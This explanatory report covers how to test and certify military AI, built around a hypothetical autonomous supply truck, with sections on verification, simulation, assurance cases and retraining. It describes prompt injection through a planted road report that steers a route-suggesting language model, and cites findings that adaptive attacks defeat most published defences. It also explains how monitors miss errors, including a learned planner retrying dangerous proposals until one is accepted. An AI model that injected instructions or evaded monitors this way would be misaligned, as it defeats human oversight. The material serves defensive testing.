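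A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software, which helps a program check for libraries with known flaws. It can list the pretrained model on which the detector builds, but not what that model learned. Programs also have less outside assurance about their suppliers than the Pentagon had planned. The Department of War has suspended the next phase of its certification scheme for contractors, due in November 2026, under its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. In the meantime, it relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

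### Instructions hidden in text

The truck's detector does not read text, but the depot might use a language model to summarize reports from the road and suggest routes. An enemy who can get a report into the system could include an instruction to recommend a particular bridge. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the reports as one stream of text and may treat part of a report as an instruction.

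A tester can plant such sentences in a few hundred reports and count how often the model follows them. The count depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its own rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. A fixed set of hostile sentences is a useful regression test after an update, but passing it is weak evidence that the model would resist an enemy who can revise the wording.

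It is more productive to test what the model can do once someone has deceived it. If it can only suggest a route to an officer who also sees the original reports, testers can measure how often officers catch a bad suggestion. If it can send trucks out by itself, one deceptive sentence could redirect a convoy. Engineers can use ordinary software to remove the model's permission to send trucks, and testers can check that restriction about as reliably as they can check the signature on a truck's settings file.

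### The Pentagon's guide to AI security controls

Most of these measurements have no natural place on a list of controls written for computers and networks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps programs choose controls from the existing CNSSI 1253 catalogue for AI. It takes its threats largely from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems that the research organisation MITRE maintains, and sorts them by stage of a system's life:

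| Stage | Examples of threats | Examples of recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Compromised hardware, data, software or models | Supplier reviews, records of origin, tamper detection |
| Development | Poisoning, unauthorized access, wrong configuration | Access limits, change control, integrity checks, penetration tests |
| Use | Evasion, model theft, inference about training data, injection | Account management, least privilege, limits on remote access |
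| Monitoring | Abnormal behaviour, floods of misleading input | Security scans, patches, control reviews at least once a year |

The protections match poisoning, theft and supplier attacks reasonably well. Someone who cannot reach the training files cannot change them, and records of origin help investigators trace a bad batch of images. The protections match sensor attacks poorly. The guide lists 23 threats to a system in use, including "Evade Model", but its only response to them is one general statement about configuration, identification, encryption, contingency plans, scanning and monitoring. Even if a program put all these protections in place, the detector would respond to the patterned jacket as it did before.

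Some entries also seem to have been carried over from office computing. In the development table, the Pentagon marks automatic logout after inactivity as a priority for AI models. That makes sense for a person's account on the training server, but not for a detector, which has no login session.

The Department of Defense advises testing AI in a realistic contested environment to make sure that its protections work, since the guide does not treat controls as sufficient. If a scan of the supporting computers finds serious flaws, administrators have to repair them and have the model retested, in case the repairs changed how it runs. However, scanners mainly check for catalogued flaws in software and configuration, and the catalogue will not include a particular detector's failure to detect people wearing a particular jacket.

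The system boundary encloses everything that one authorization covers. In the guide, it surrounds the infrastructure layer, which for the truck means the computer, operating system and connections that support the detector. That layer needs an authorization to operate. The detector goes through a shorter process called Assess Only instead of needing its own authorization. This process produces evidence about the detector's origin, scans and tests for the truck's authorization package. The guide treats autonomous vehicles the same way as weapons, so the truck's program follows the full RMF process for the vehicle.

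This arrangement avoids two separate approvals for parts that nobody would use separately. It also lets a team change the model without always starting a new authorization, and the authorizing official decides when one is needed. The risk is that reviewers may overlook the detector because it is one attachment among many in a package about computers and networks. The guide adds to that risk by stating that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although it asks them to consider performance figures in their decisions.

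The distinction between performance and security is hard to apply to the jacket trial. The miss rate is a measure of performance, but an enemy caused its rise of 35 percentage points. The official may therefore treat the result as a performance problem and leave it to the program manager, who may treat it as a security problem and leave it to the official. The guide at least tells teams to include the model's test results in the security package. The test plan should also name the person who has to act on them.

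Nearly everything else is up to each organisation. The guide is advice and best practice, apart from the existing policies it cites. Stakeholders decide which of its controls are appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The Department of Defense concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough for a model. Some freedom is sensible, since a truck inside a guarded depot faces fewer attackers than one near the front. But two officials could consider the same truck, enemy and jacket trial and reach opposite decisions that are both consistent with the guide.

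### The missing appendix

The Department of Defense's AI test guidebook refers readers to Version 3 of the department's cyber testing guidebook for more specific advice. Version 3 came out in June 2025 with appendices on subjects such as supply chains, commercial cloud services and contracts, but the AI material was not ready. Standard's slides from the end of July list it as Appendix M, a separate online document due in August.

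It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published Appendix M. The slides give only its title, "Cyber DT&E for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems", and the February 2026 manual does not list it as a reference. As part of a guidebook, it would offer advice, not requirements. A truck program can't count on it to specify how many attack patterns to try, how much access to give the testers or what miss rate under attack to accept. The working group has to decide these points itself and write them into the test plan and the contract.

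## Can monitors, proofs and simulation supply the missing evidence?

Test runs can estimate how often the truck's detector misses people in familiar conditions, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Engineers can make the truck depend less on the detector, prove facts about the detector mathematically, search for its failures by computer, or test it in a simulator. Each method replaces some of the missing evidence with an assumption, and the certifier has to judge whether that assumption holds.

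### How runtime assurance works

The laser scanner described earlier would also stop the truck for every bush, so the engineers might let it control the brakes only when the detector is unreliable. This design is a form of runtime assurance, and it has four parts:

- The learned component, here the detector, controls the brakes most of the time.
- The trusted alternative, here the scanner and its short program, can do less but is easier to verify.
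- A monitor checks during use whether the detector is dependable.
- A switching rule determines when control passes to the scanner and when it returns.

Engineers often call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup does not have to match the learned component's abilities. The scanner can't tell a person from a bush, but it only has to stop the truck. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance also needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so a monitor that only sounds an alarm is not enough.

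In the AI test guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests that a monitor might check whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. The truck's monitor could compare the brightness and sharpness of each image with those of the training images, and rerun the detector on slightly altered copies of the image.

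The switching rule has to leave the alternative enough time to work. The scanner's range is 12 metres, and at 10 metres per second the truck needs 10 metres to stop. That leaves only 2 metres, or 0.2 seconds, for the monitor and the switch to act. If they need half a second, the engineers have to limit the truck to about 8.7 metres per second. *Learning When to Act* (2026) applies the same principle to a controller that learns by trial and reward. A backup takes over when the angle predicted for the next step passes a threshold, which the designers set below the angle at which the backup would need its full power.

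### What the monitor adds to safety

Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 encounters. The monitor misses 1% of those errors, and when it does catch one, the scanner fails to stop the truck 1% of the time. The rate of unsafe encounters is then

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00002

or about 2 in 100,000, which is fifty times better than the detector alone. But the monitor may fail on the same inputs as the detector, for example because both use the same dirty camera. If it misses 30% of the dangerous errors, the rate becomes

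0.001 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000, only three times better than the detector alone. A perfect scanner would barely improve this figure, because the scanner never gets control in the encounters that the monitor misses.

The calculation requires the monitor's miss rate among the detector's own errors, which takes a lot of testing to measure. By the 3/n rule, the monitor must catch about 300 such errors without missing any to support a miss rate of no more than 1%. If the detector makes one error per 1,000 encounters, testers would have to run about 300,000 encounters to see that many. They will usually have to create errors instead, by replaying images that the detector got wrong, smearing the lens, or replacing the detector with a program that never reports anybody.

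*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) includes that last kind of test in a plan for a hypothetical flight in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation. Some tests of the safeguards use a scripted controller in place of the network. A script can test the switch and the backup thoroughly, but its errors may be much easier to catch than the network's.

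A certifier who accepts the figure of 2 in 100,000 is therefore relying mainly on the claim that the artificial errors resemble the natural ones. The figure also depends on the assumption that the monitor's errors are random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that existing guarantees assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones, so they do not cover an enemy who corrupts the monitor's inputs.

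### What developmental testers have to verify

The Department of Defense warns in the AI test guidebook that runtime assurance can make testing harder, because the parts can interact in new ways. It lists six things for developmental testers to verify. On the truck, they might lead to these tests:

| What testers verify | A test for the truck |
|---|---|
| The monitor reliably identifies when the model is and is not dependable | Replay a mixture of the detector's errors and its correct answers, and count the monitor's mistakes on each |
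| Switching in both directions is timely, effective and reliable | Measure the delay from the monitor's signal to the scanner's control of the brakes, at full speed and on slopes |
| The alternative does the job when it takes over | Test the scanner in the dust, rain and glare that trigger a switch |
| The parts do not interact harmfully | Drive through broken shade and see whether control passes back and forth |
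| A human alternative has no problems with attention, fatigue or response time | Test the soldier with the real number of trucks and a full shift |
| Everything works within the available power and cooling | Run all the computers together on a hot day |

The third test is easy to get wrong. The scanner might fail once in 1,000 encounters overall but once in ten in thick dust. If dust makes the monitor switch, the calculation should use the one-in-ten rate.

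A monitor also covers only the property that it watches. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations of vehicles with faults such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults, and vehicles entered restricted zones in about 31% of runs. Similarly, a truck could brake perfectly for people while driving down a road that the enemy has mined.

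A monitor can't detect some dangers with the sensors on board. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on any such monitor in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. If two situations need different decisions but give the monitor identical readings, the chance of an unsafe decision in one and the chance of a needless refusal in the other must add up to at least 100%. Suppose thick dust makes a road with a person on it look the same to the monitor as an empty one. A truck that drives on in only 1% of the cases with a person must then stop in at least 99% of the cases without one. Another sensor might overcome this limit, but better software can't.

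Wan and colleagues also show how repeated attempts can defeat a monitor. Suppose a learned planner proposes routes, and the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous ones. If the planner tries ten dangerous routes and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testing one proposal at a time would measure only the 5% error rate, so testers need to let the planner retry as it would in service.

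### The cost of needless switches

The unsafe rates above leave out false alarms, when the monitor hands control to the scanner even though the detector is working well. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of one-minute periods, an eight-hour drive has 24 needless switches. The truck may then stop for bushes, bunch up with the vehicles behind it, or stay longer within range of an enemy. Soldiers who tire of this may look for a way to turn the monitor off.

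The false-alarm rate can also change between tuning and use. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, a monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% in later evaluation. At that rate, the truck would have 127 needless switches in a day instead of 24. A different kind of monitor had a rate of 2.3%, so the increase is not inevitable.

*RESCUE* also shows how an accidental feature of the trials can inflate a monitor's score. One warning signal, the time since the robot last made progress, scored 0.979 at telling failures from successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But every failed run had reached the time limit, so the signal was partly measuring how long the run had lasted. Correcting for run length lowered the score to 0.637. A test team should therefore check that the truck's monitor is not picking up a similar feature, such as the time of day if testers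 always stage failures in the afternoon.

### Evidence from aircraft

Runtime assurance is better suited to keeping an aircraft within its limits than to finding people on a road. An aircraft's instruments can measure altitude, speed and position directly, but the truck has no instrument that measures whether a person is present.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for flight experiments. Guardrails repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The smallest margin along that path determines how much the system intervenes. For example, if the aircraft is at 1,500 metres, the return to level flight would lose 400 metres and the minimum altitude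 is 1,000 metres, the margin is 100 metres.

Some older systems take control away from the pilot completely when the margin runs out. Guardrails instead blends the pilot's command with the backup command, using a weight λ that runs from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup). In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

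These flights are good evidence that the safeguard can work on a real fighter, but a human was flying, and a neural network may produce stranger commands than a pilot who is trying to challenge the safeguard. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related safeguard with a neural network, but only on a simulated X-62A.

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes early flights against simulated adversaries. In May 2024, the aircraft carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A still did not use real-world sensors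 or face contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

The Air Force has since filled part of the first gap. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flying the X-62A intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target aircraft as a T-38, a jet trainer. The X-62A followed the AI's commands only within limits set by its users (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

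The Air Force is also moving beyond a single experimental aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. During the tests, a human "on the loop" supervises the AI and can step in.

A certifier can conclude from these flights that learned controllers can fly a fighter through planned manoeuvres under supervision. There were too few flights to show much about reliability. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded and were a random sample of real missions, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 9. A certifier would also want to know how often the limits or the pilot had to correct the AI, because an intercept that succeeds after a correction is evidence for the safeguards, not for the controller.

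### Keeping mission software away from flight controls

The same idea can apply to the design of a whole aircraft. In July 2026 the Air Force published two reference architectures, which are standard designs for how software and hardware fit together. One covers mission systems such as sensors, and the other, called A-GRA, covers autonomy software. Both separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems so that the service can update the mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026).

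The Air Force has used A-GRA on the prototypes of its uncrewed combat aircraft. In February 2026, General Atomics used it to install autonomy software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A. Another prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, later switched from one company's autonomy software to another's during a single flight. These events show that the software is interchangeable, but not how the aircraft would respond if one of the programs issued a dangerous command.

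The airworthiness argument works only if mission software cannot bypass the monitor to reach the controls, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass condition. They prove that the monitor can then limit the risk whatever the learned component proposes, provided that the backup is sound and the monitor's risk estimates hold for any proposal. Testers can check the separation by making the mission software crash, flood the connection with messages and command impossible turns. They also need to look for shared parts, because overloading a shared computer or power supply could disable both sides at once.

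Even a perfect separation between safety-critical and mission software protects only what is on the safety-critical side. An aircraft can stay within every flight limit while its mission software leads it to the wrong place. The problem is harder for the supply truck because its learned detector performs a safety function. Engineers can put a learned route planner on the mission side, but missing a person would be just as dangerous if they moved the detector there.

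### How a proof about a neural network works

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the engineer specifies an input region and a property that the output should have throughout it. A verification tool then tries either to prove that the property holds across the region or to find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. If the tool runs out of time, the engineer still does not know whether the property holds.

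The toy detector from earlier, whose score depends only on brightness b, shows how this works:

s(b) = 0.9 − 40·max(0, b − 0.48) + 80·max(0, b − 0.50) − 40·max(0, b − 0.52)

Suppose the property is that the score is at least 0.5, and the region is every brightness from 0.40 to 0.60. The score changes slope only at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Between those points it follows a straight line, so its lowest value on each stretch is at one end. A tool therefore needs to check only five values, which are those three points and the two ends of the region. It finds the counterexample at 0.50, where the score is 0.1. If the engineer narrows the region to 0.52–0.60, two checks prove the property for every brightness in it, including values nobody has tested.

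In a real network, each extra unit can double the number of straight pieces, so a tool can't check them all. Instead it calculates limits that the output cannot cross. A crude method treats the three max terms as if they varied separately, and finds that the toy score cannot fall below −7.1. That limit is too loose to show whether the score stays above 0.5, so the tool splits the region and calculates limits for each part. Between 0.40 and 0.48 all three terms are zero, so the score is exactly 0.9 and that part needs no more checking. The best tools use much tighter limits, but they still rely on splitting.

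### What verification tools can handle

The standard example in verification is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that researchers have used to measure progress since 2017. The networks advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They belong to the ACAS X family, which the US aviation regulator commissioned to replace TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores the possible turns.

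An annual competition now compares the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 round had 13 tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN:

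| Type of network | Parameters | Input numbers | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

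The problems for VGG16 date from 2022 and those for the transformers from 2023, so these sizes were not new in 2026. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because the type of network and the size of the input region also matter. The tool settled all 18 questions about VGG16 but did not settle 77 of the 200 about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. The AI test guidebook's example of a verified network has 10,000 units and comes from a 2018 paper, so it understates what tools can now do, although the networks in a modern language model are still far beyond them.

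Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. For one image classifier in the competition, Ladner and colleagues report that 84% of its answers were right and that a tool could prove 66% of them stable when every input number changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Another classifier, trained for changes of up to 8/255, got 57% right, with proofs for 35%. A truck's detector trained to be easier to verify might therefore miss more people in ordinary use.

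The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave a wrong answer or failed to give a valid counterexample at least once in the competition's regular track. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers use approximations. A result very close to the limit can therefore change with the software that runs the network. A certifier should ask for a second tool's result and check that the proof applies to the version of the detector on the truck, with the same arithmetic.

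### From input numbers to the real world

A proof for ACAS Xu covers every combination of the five input numbers within a region. Each number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a region such as "the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left". The proof does not show whether the sensors measured the distance correctly or whether the network's recommended turn would prevent a collision.

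The gap is much wider for a camera. The truck must detect any person at 15 metres, but nobody can write down which sets of pixel values show a person. Engineers usually choose a region they can write down, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1/255 of its range. A proof for that region rules out failures from faint noise. It does not cover the same person crouching or turning round, since either movement changes many pixels by far more than that.

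One way to narrow the gap is to put a second network in front of the first, a generator that turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. Two of the competition's sets of problems do this. One set concerns a camera that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, and the generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Most of the leading tools settled all 60 of these problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The input regions now have a physical meaning, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and it may not produce some real conditions, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

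A sound proof lets a certifier conclude that one exact network has one exact property for every input in the region it covers. Any conclusion about people or aircraft depends on whether that region contains the inputs the system will receive. Proofs are therefore most useful for components with a few well-understood inputs, such as a small network that chooses braking force from speed and distance. A counterexample is also useful, but engineers have to find out whether such an input could occur on a road.

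### Automated search for failures

When a proof isn't feasible, a program can still search for failures. The earlier search looked for the smallest margin between the truck and a person, while *Adaptive Stress Testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the other aircraft's movements, and receives a higher reward for reaching a failure through likely disturbances than through unlikely ones.

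For the truck, such a search might find that the detector misses people who crouch at dusk in rain and people who carry mirrors in fog. If 2% of people crouch, 10% of encounters happen at dusk and 5% in rain, and these are independent, the first combination occurs once in 10,000 encounters. If the second occurs once in 10 million, engineers should normally work on the first failure before the second, but this ranking may be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate.

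Random simulation can estimate how often failures happen, which a search for failures cannot do. In about six million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was roughly 1.7 per 10,000 with ACAS X, compared with 2.2 with TCAS.

A search also needs a way to recognize a failure without a person checking every image. The Department of Defense recommends metamorphic testing, which uses known relations between inputs instead of known answers. Testers may not have a label for an image, but they know that flipping it left to right should not make a person disappear. If the detector's answer changes, at least one answer is wrong. This method misses consistent errors, such as overlooking everyone in a white smock.

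Unlike a series of random runs with no failures, a search that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate. The toy detector shows one way a search can miss a failure. Many searches follow the slope of the score, moving the input in whichever direction makes the score fall. At a brightness of 0.40, the toy detector's score is flat at 0.9, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. It can stop there without finding a failure, even though the score drops to 0.1 at a brightness of 0.50. Repeating the search a thousand times from the same starting point would not help.

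Search methods differ greatly in how many counterexamples they find. One set in the verification competition has 60 problems, many with counterexamples that the designers hid. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. PyRAT, which came third overall, found seven, and CORA found none. A certifier who saw only CORA's results might have thought there were none to find. How much a certifier can conclude from a search that finds no counterexamples therefore depends on how well the method has found planted failures before, and on whether those failures resemble real ones.

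### When to believe a simulator

Simulation lets a team run more trials than it could stage on a range, including trials that would be too dangerous with real people. It can support random and search-based testing. But the results describe the simulated world, and a simulator that works well for conventional software may mislead a team testing a learned component.

The rule that brakes for anything taller than a metre within thirty metres uses only height and distance, so a simulator that gets those two numbers right will trigger it correctly even if the sand is the wrong colour. The detector uses all the pixels, so a difference in sand texture, image compression or camera noise might change its answer, even if no person would notice it. Accreditation of the simulator for testing the rule therefore doesn't cover testing the detector.

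A simulator may also misrepresent timing by delivering images at regular intervals, while the truck's busy computer drops some and delays others. In its AI test guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that tests may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processor. To run that software in a simulator, the government needs the legal rights to it and people who know how to use it.

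Comparing average results is not enough to validate a simulator. Suppose a team films 200 real approaches to a dummy and recreates each one in the simulator. The detector misses the dummy in 12 of the real approaches and 12 of the simulated ones, so the miss rate is 6% in both. But if only two of the real misses also occur in the simulator, it has failed to reproduce the other ten. The team could not rely on it to identify dangerous conditions, and its miss rate might be wrong if the mix of conditions changed.

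The team can make this comparison only where it has real data, but it often wants a simulator because real tests are impractical. The Department of Defense acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulator for conditions where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may change sharply. Running more simulations can't make up for the missing data. Three million simulated encounters without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in a million in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that affects 1 in 1,000 real encounters, such as low sun on a dusty lens, the detector might fail in all of them, making the real failure rate a thousand times higher.

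The guidebook suggests a series of increasingly detailed simulators, together with live tests. Researchers working on collision avoidance for the X-62A followed part of this pattern. They designed the safeguard with a simple aircraft model, then checked it on a more detailed one based on flight-test data. A failure on the detailed model would have shown that the simple one was not good enough. For the truck, the last step would be to repeat selected runs on a real road, especially those that came close to failure.

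Simulated results are evidence about the road to the extent that the simulator reproduces the features the detector responds to. Nobody has a full list of those features, so the certifier has to rely on matched real trials and limit the conclusion to conditions close to those the trials covered.

Monitoring in service can catch some of the remaining errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for mathematical guarantees that depend on a model of the world and may fail if the model is wrong. The monitor observes the real system and raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the guarantee no longer holds, while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The alarm can come only after the system has run for some time on a wrong assumption, which may be too late to keep a vehicle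 from hitting someone in the road.

The truck's design can also reduce how much of the simulation must be accurate. The Department of Defense notes that when a monitor governs a learned component, the monitor may need a highly accurate simulation while the learned component can use a rougher one. The laser scanner measures height and distance, which engineers can simulate and check far more easily than every pixel of a camera image. But this helps only when the scanner has control, so the team still needs real trials to measure how often the monitor fails to hand control to the scanner.

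## How is the evidence combined, and when must a changed model be certified again?

By the end of developmental testing, the supply truck's program might have miss rates from road trials, failures found by automated search, simulator results and records of unsuccessful attacks. Different teams produced these results, sometimes with different versions of the detector, and no formula combines them into a decision. Someone has to explain why the combined evidence is enough to let the truck drive near people.

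An assurance case is a document that sets out a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two and, ideally, the doubts that remain. British defence programs have long written such cases for safety. For American military AI the idea is still a proposal, which staff from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations made in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

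### An assurance case for the truck

Kapusta and colleagues give every AI system the same top claim, which is that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". A program then breaks this down into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the truck, one of them might be that it poses no unacceptable risk to people in its path, on the approved roads and in the approved light and weather. Two further claims support that one:

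| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the truck stops in time for the people it encounters | 3,000 random encounters without a miss; joint tests of the detector and laser scanner in dust | Few people in the trials carried large loads |
| Security: each truck runs the software that the testers tested | The truck rejected ten altered files out of ten; units lock the port cover | A tester with a laptop changed the score threshold through the maintenance port |

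The argument is that the trials show how the tested software behaves, and the security evidence shows that the trucks on the road have that software. The conclusion does not hold if either part of the argument fails.

Specialists call these doubts "defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a claim is false, from an undercutting one, which is a reason to distrust the support for it. The laptop test rebuts the security claim, because someone did change the software. It also undercuts the safety claim. It doesn't contradict any of the trial results, but the truck tested in the 3,000 encounters may differ from the one on the road.

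The program first prepares the claims and agrees on what evidence they need and who will review it. It then tests, repairs and retests until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, it monitors the truck and reopens the case when something important changes. Kapusta and colleagues intend this process to supplement the existing safety and cybersecurity processes, so that one test report can serve several offices. They leave the tolerable risk, the test methods and the division of responsibilities to each program, and acknowledge that anyone applying the framework will need more detail.

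### How an attack undermines safety evidence

Suppose the 3,000 clean encounters support a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, and an intruder's settings file makes the truck miss 65% of people, as in the earlier hypothetical test. If the chance that a truck has the altered file is q, the bound on its overall miss rate is

(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.65

If q is 1%, the result is about 0.0075, or 1 in 130, and tampering accounts for most of it. Tampering would add more risk than the detector's ordinary errors unless q stayed below about 1 in 650. No test can measure q, because it depends on what an enemy decides to do. The safety authority therefore relies on a security judgment with no error bar, and should at least know who made it and on what grounds.

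Neither claim in the table covers the attack jacket, which alters no software and does not appear in random encounters. Kapusta and colleagues describe the same gap in the reviews of a robot, where neither the penetration testers nor the safety board examines an input designed to cause a dangerous movement. The truck's case needs a third claim, that people who try to deceive the detector cannot make it miss them much more often. The jacket trial is the evidence for or against that claim.

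The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires teams to include AI security risks, such as data poisoning, in the security parts of the relevant safety cases. Their risk analyses should cover both benign and adversarial environments.

### When safety and security conflict

Each authority can also make the other's job harder. Suppose a supplier finds that an attacker could take control of the truck through its radio, and issues a fix the same day. The security staff want it installed at once. The fix leaves the detector unchanged, but it checks every message more thoroughly, which raises the delay between the camera and the brakes from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the truck now needs 18 metres to stop instead of 15, so the old trials no longer show that it stops in time.

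Repeating 3,000 encounters would take about ten days. During that time, the officials can leave the trucks open to attack, run them with out-of-date safety evidence or park them. Lowering the speed limit may be better. At 8.8 metres per second, the repaired truck again stops within 15 metres (0.8 × 8.8 + 8.8²/10 ≈ 14.8), so the safety authority could approve that limit for the ten days once a short trial has confirmed the new delay. This works only if the two authorities have already agreed who can impose such a limit and how quickly.

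Locks cause a different conflict, because they keep intruders out of the console but can also delay a stop command. If the console locks after five idle minutes, it may be locked when the soldier needs it, since on an uneventful night the soldier may not touch it for an hour. If unlocking it takes 6 seconds, the truck covers 60 metres before the soldier can send a stop command, and in the earlier example the soldier had at most 3 seconds. The engineers could let the stop button work on a locked console and require a password only to start the truck again. An intruder who reached the console could then halt a convoy in an ambush, so the unit would have to guard the console, and the truck would still have to check automatically that the command came from that console.

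The signature check has a similar drawback. A truck that refuses to move when a file fails the check is safe at the depot, but under fire a single corrupted file could strand it with its cargo. The Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider carefully whether a failing system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". Testers can inform that choice by running the safety tests with every security control switched on, and by including cases where a login has expired or a file is rejected. If a safety team turns the controls off for convenience, it will measure a faster stop than soldiers will get in use.

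### Why retraining is different from a software fix

Suppose a programmer edits a rule so that the truck brakes for anything taller than 80 centimetres instead of a metre. The truck's behaviour changes only for objects between those heights, so the testers can concentrate on them. Retraining a model, however, changes parameters that every decision uses, so the truck's response to any object could change.

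A toy detector with two parameters illustrates the difference. It gives each person a score of w₁ × shape + w₂ × contrast, where shape measures how upright the figure looks and contrast measures how clearly it stands out. The truck brakes if the score is 0.5 or more. The old version has w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, and it misses people at night. The developers retrain it with more night images, in which contrast is useless, and this changes the weights to w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2.

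| Person | Shape | Contrast | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, daylight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standing, night | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.48 (missed) | 0.64 |
| Crouching, daylight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.42 (missed) |

The developers fixed the night problem but created a daylight problem, even though they didn't add or remove any images of crouching people. Anyone can work out which people the detector will now miss when it has two parameters, but nobody can when it has millions, so the testers can't limit their work to night scenes.

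Developers can reduce the damage by mixing the old images with the new ones, but a model may still lose an ability it had before, which specialists call catastrophic forgetting. The Ministry of Defence names this danger when it requires teams to test both the new and the existing behaviour of an updated model.

### What to test again

Retraining does not invalidate everything. A security patch can leave the detector's parameters alone and still invalidate evidence that retraining would not affect:

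| Evidence | After retraining the detector | After a patch to the truck's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Still counts if the new version runs as fast | Repeat if the delay changes |
| Miss rate for each group of people | Repeat | Replay recordings and compare decisions |
| Scanner's own tests | Still count | Repeat if the scanner uses the same computer |
| People whom both detector and scanner miss | Repeat | Repeat a sample |
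| Monitor's ability to catch the detector's errors | Repeat, because the errors are different | Check the timing |
| Soldier's response under a normal workload | Repeat if the false-alarm rate changes | Repeat if the console or login changes |
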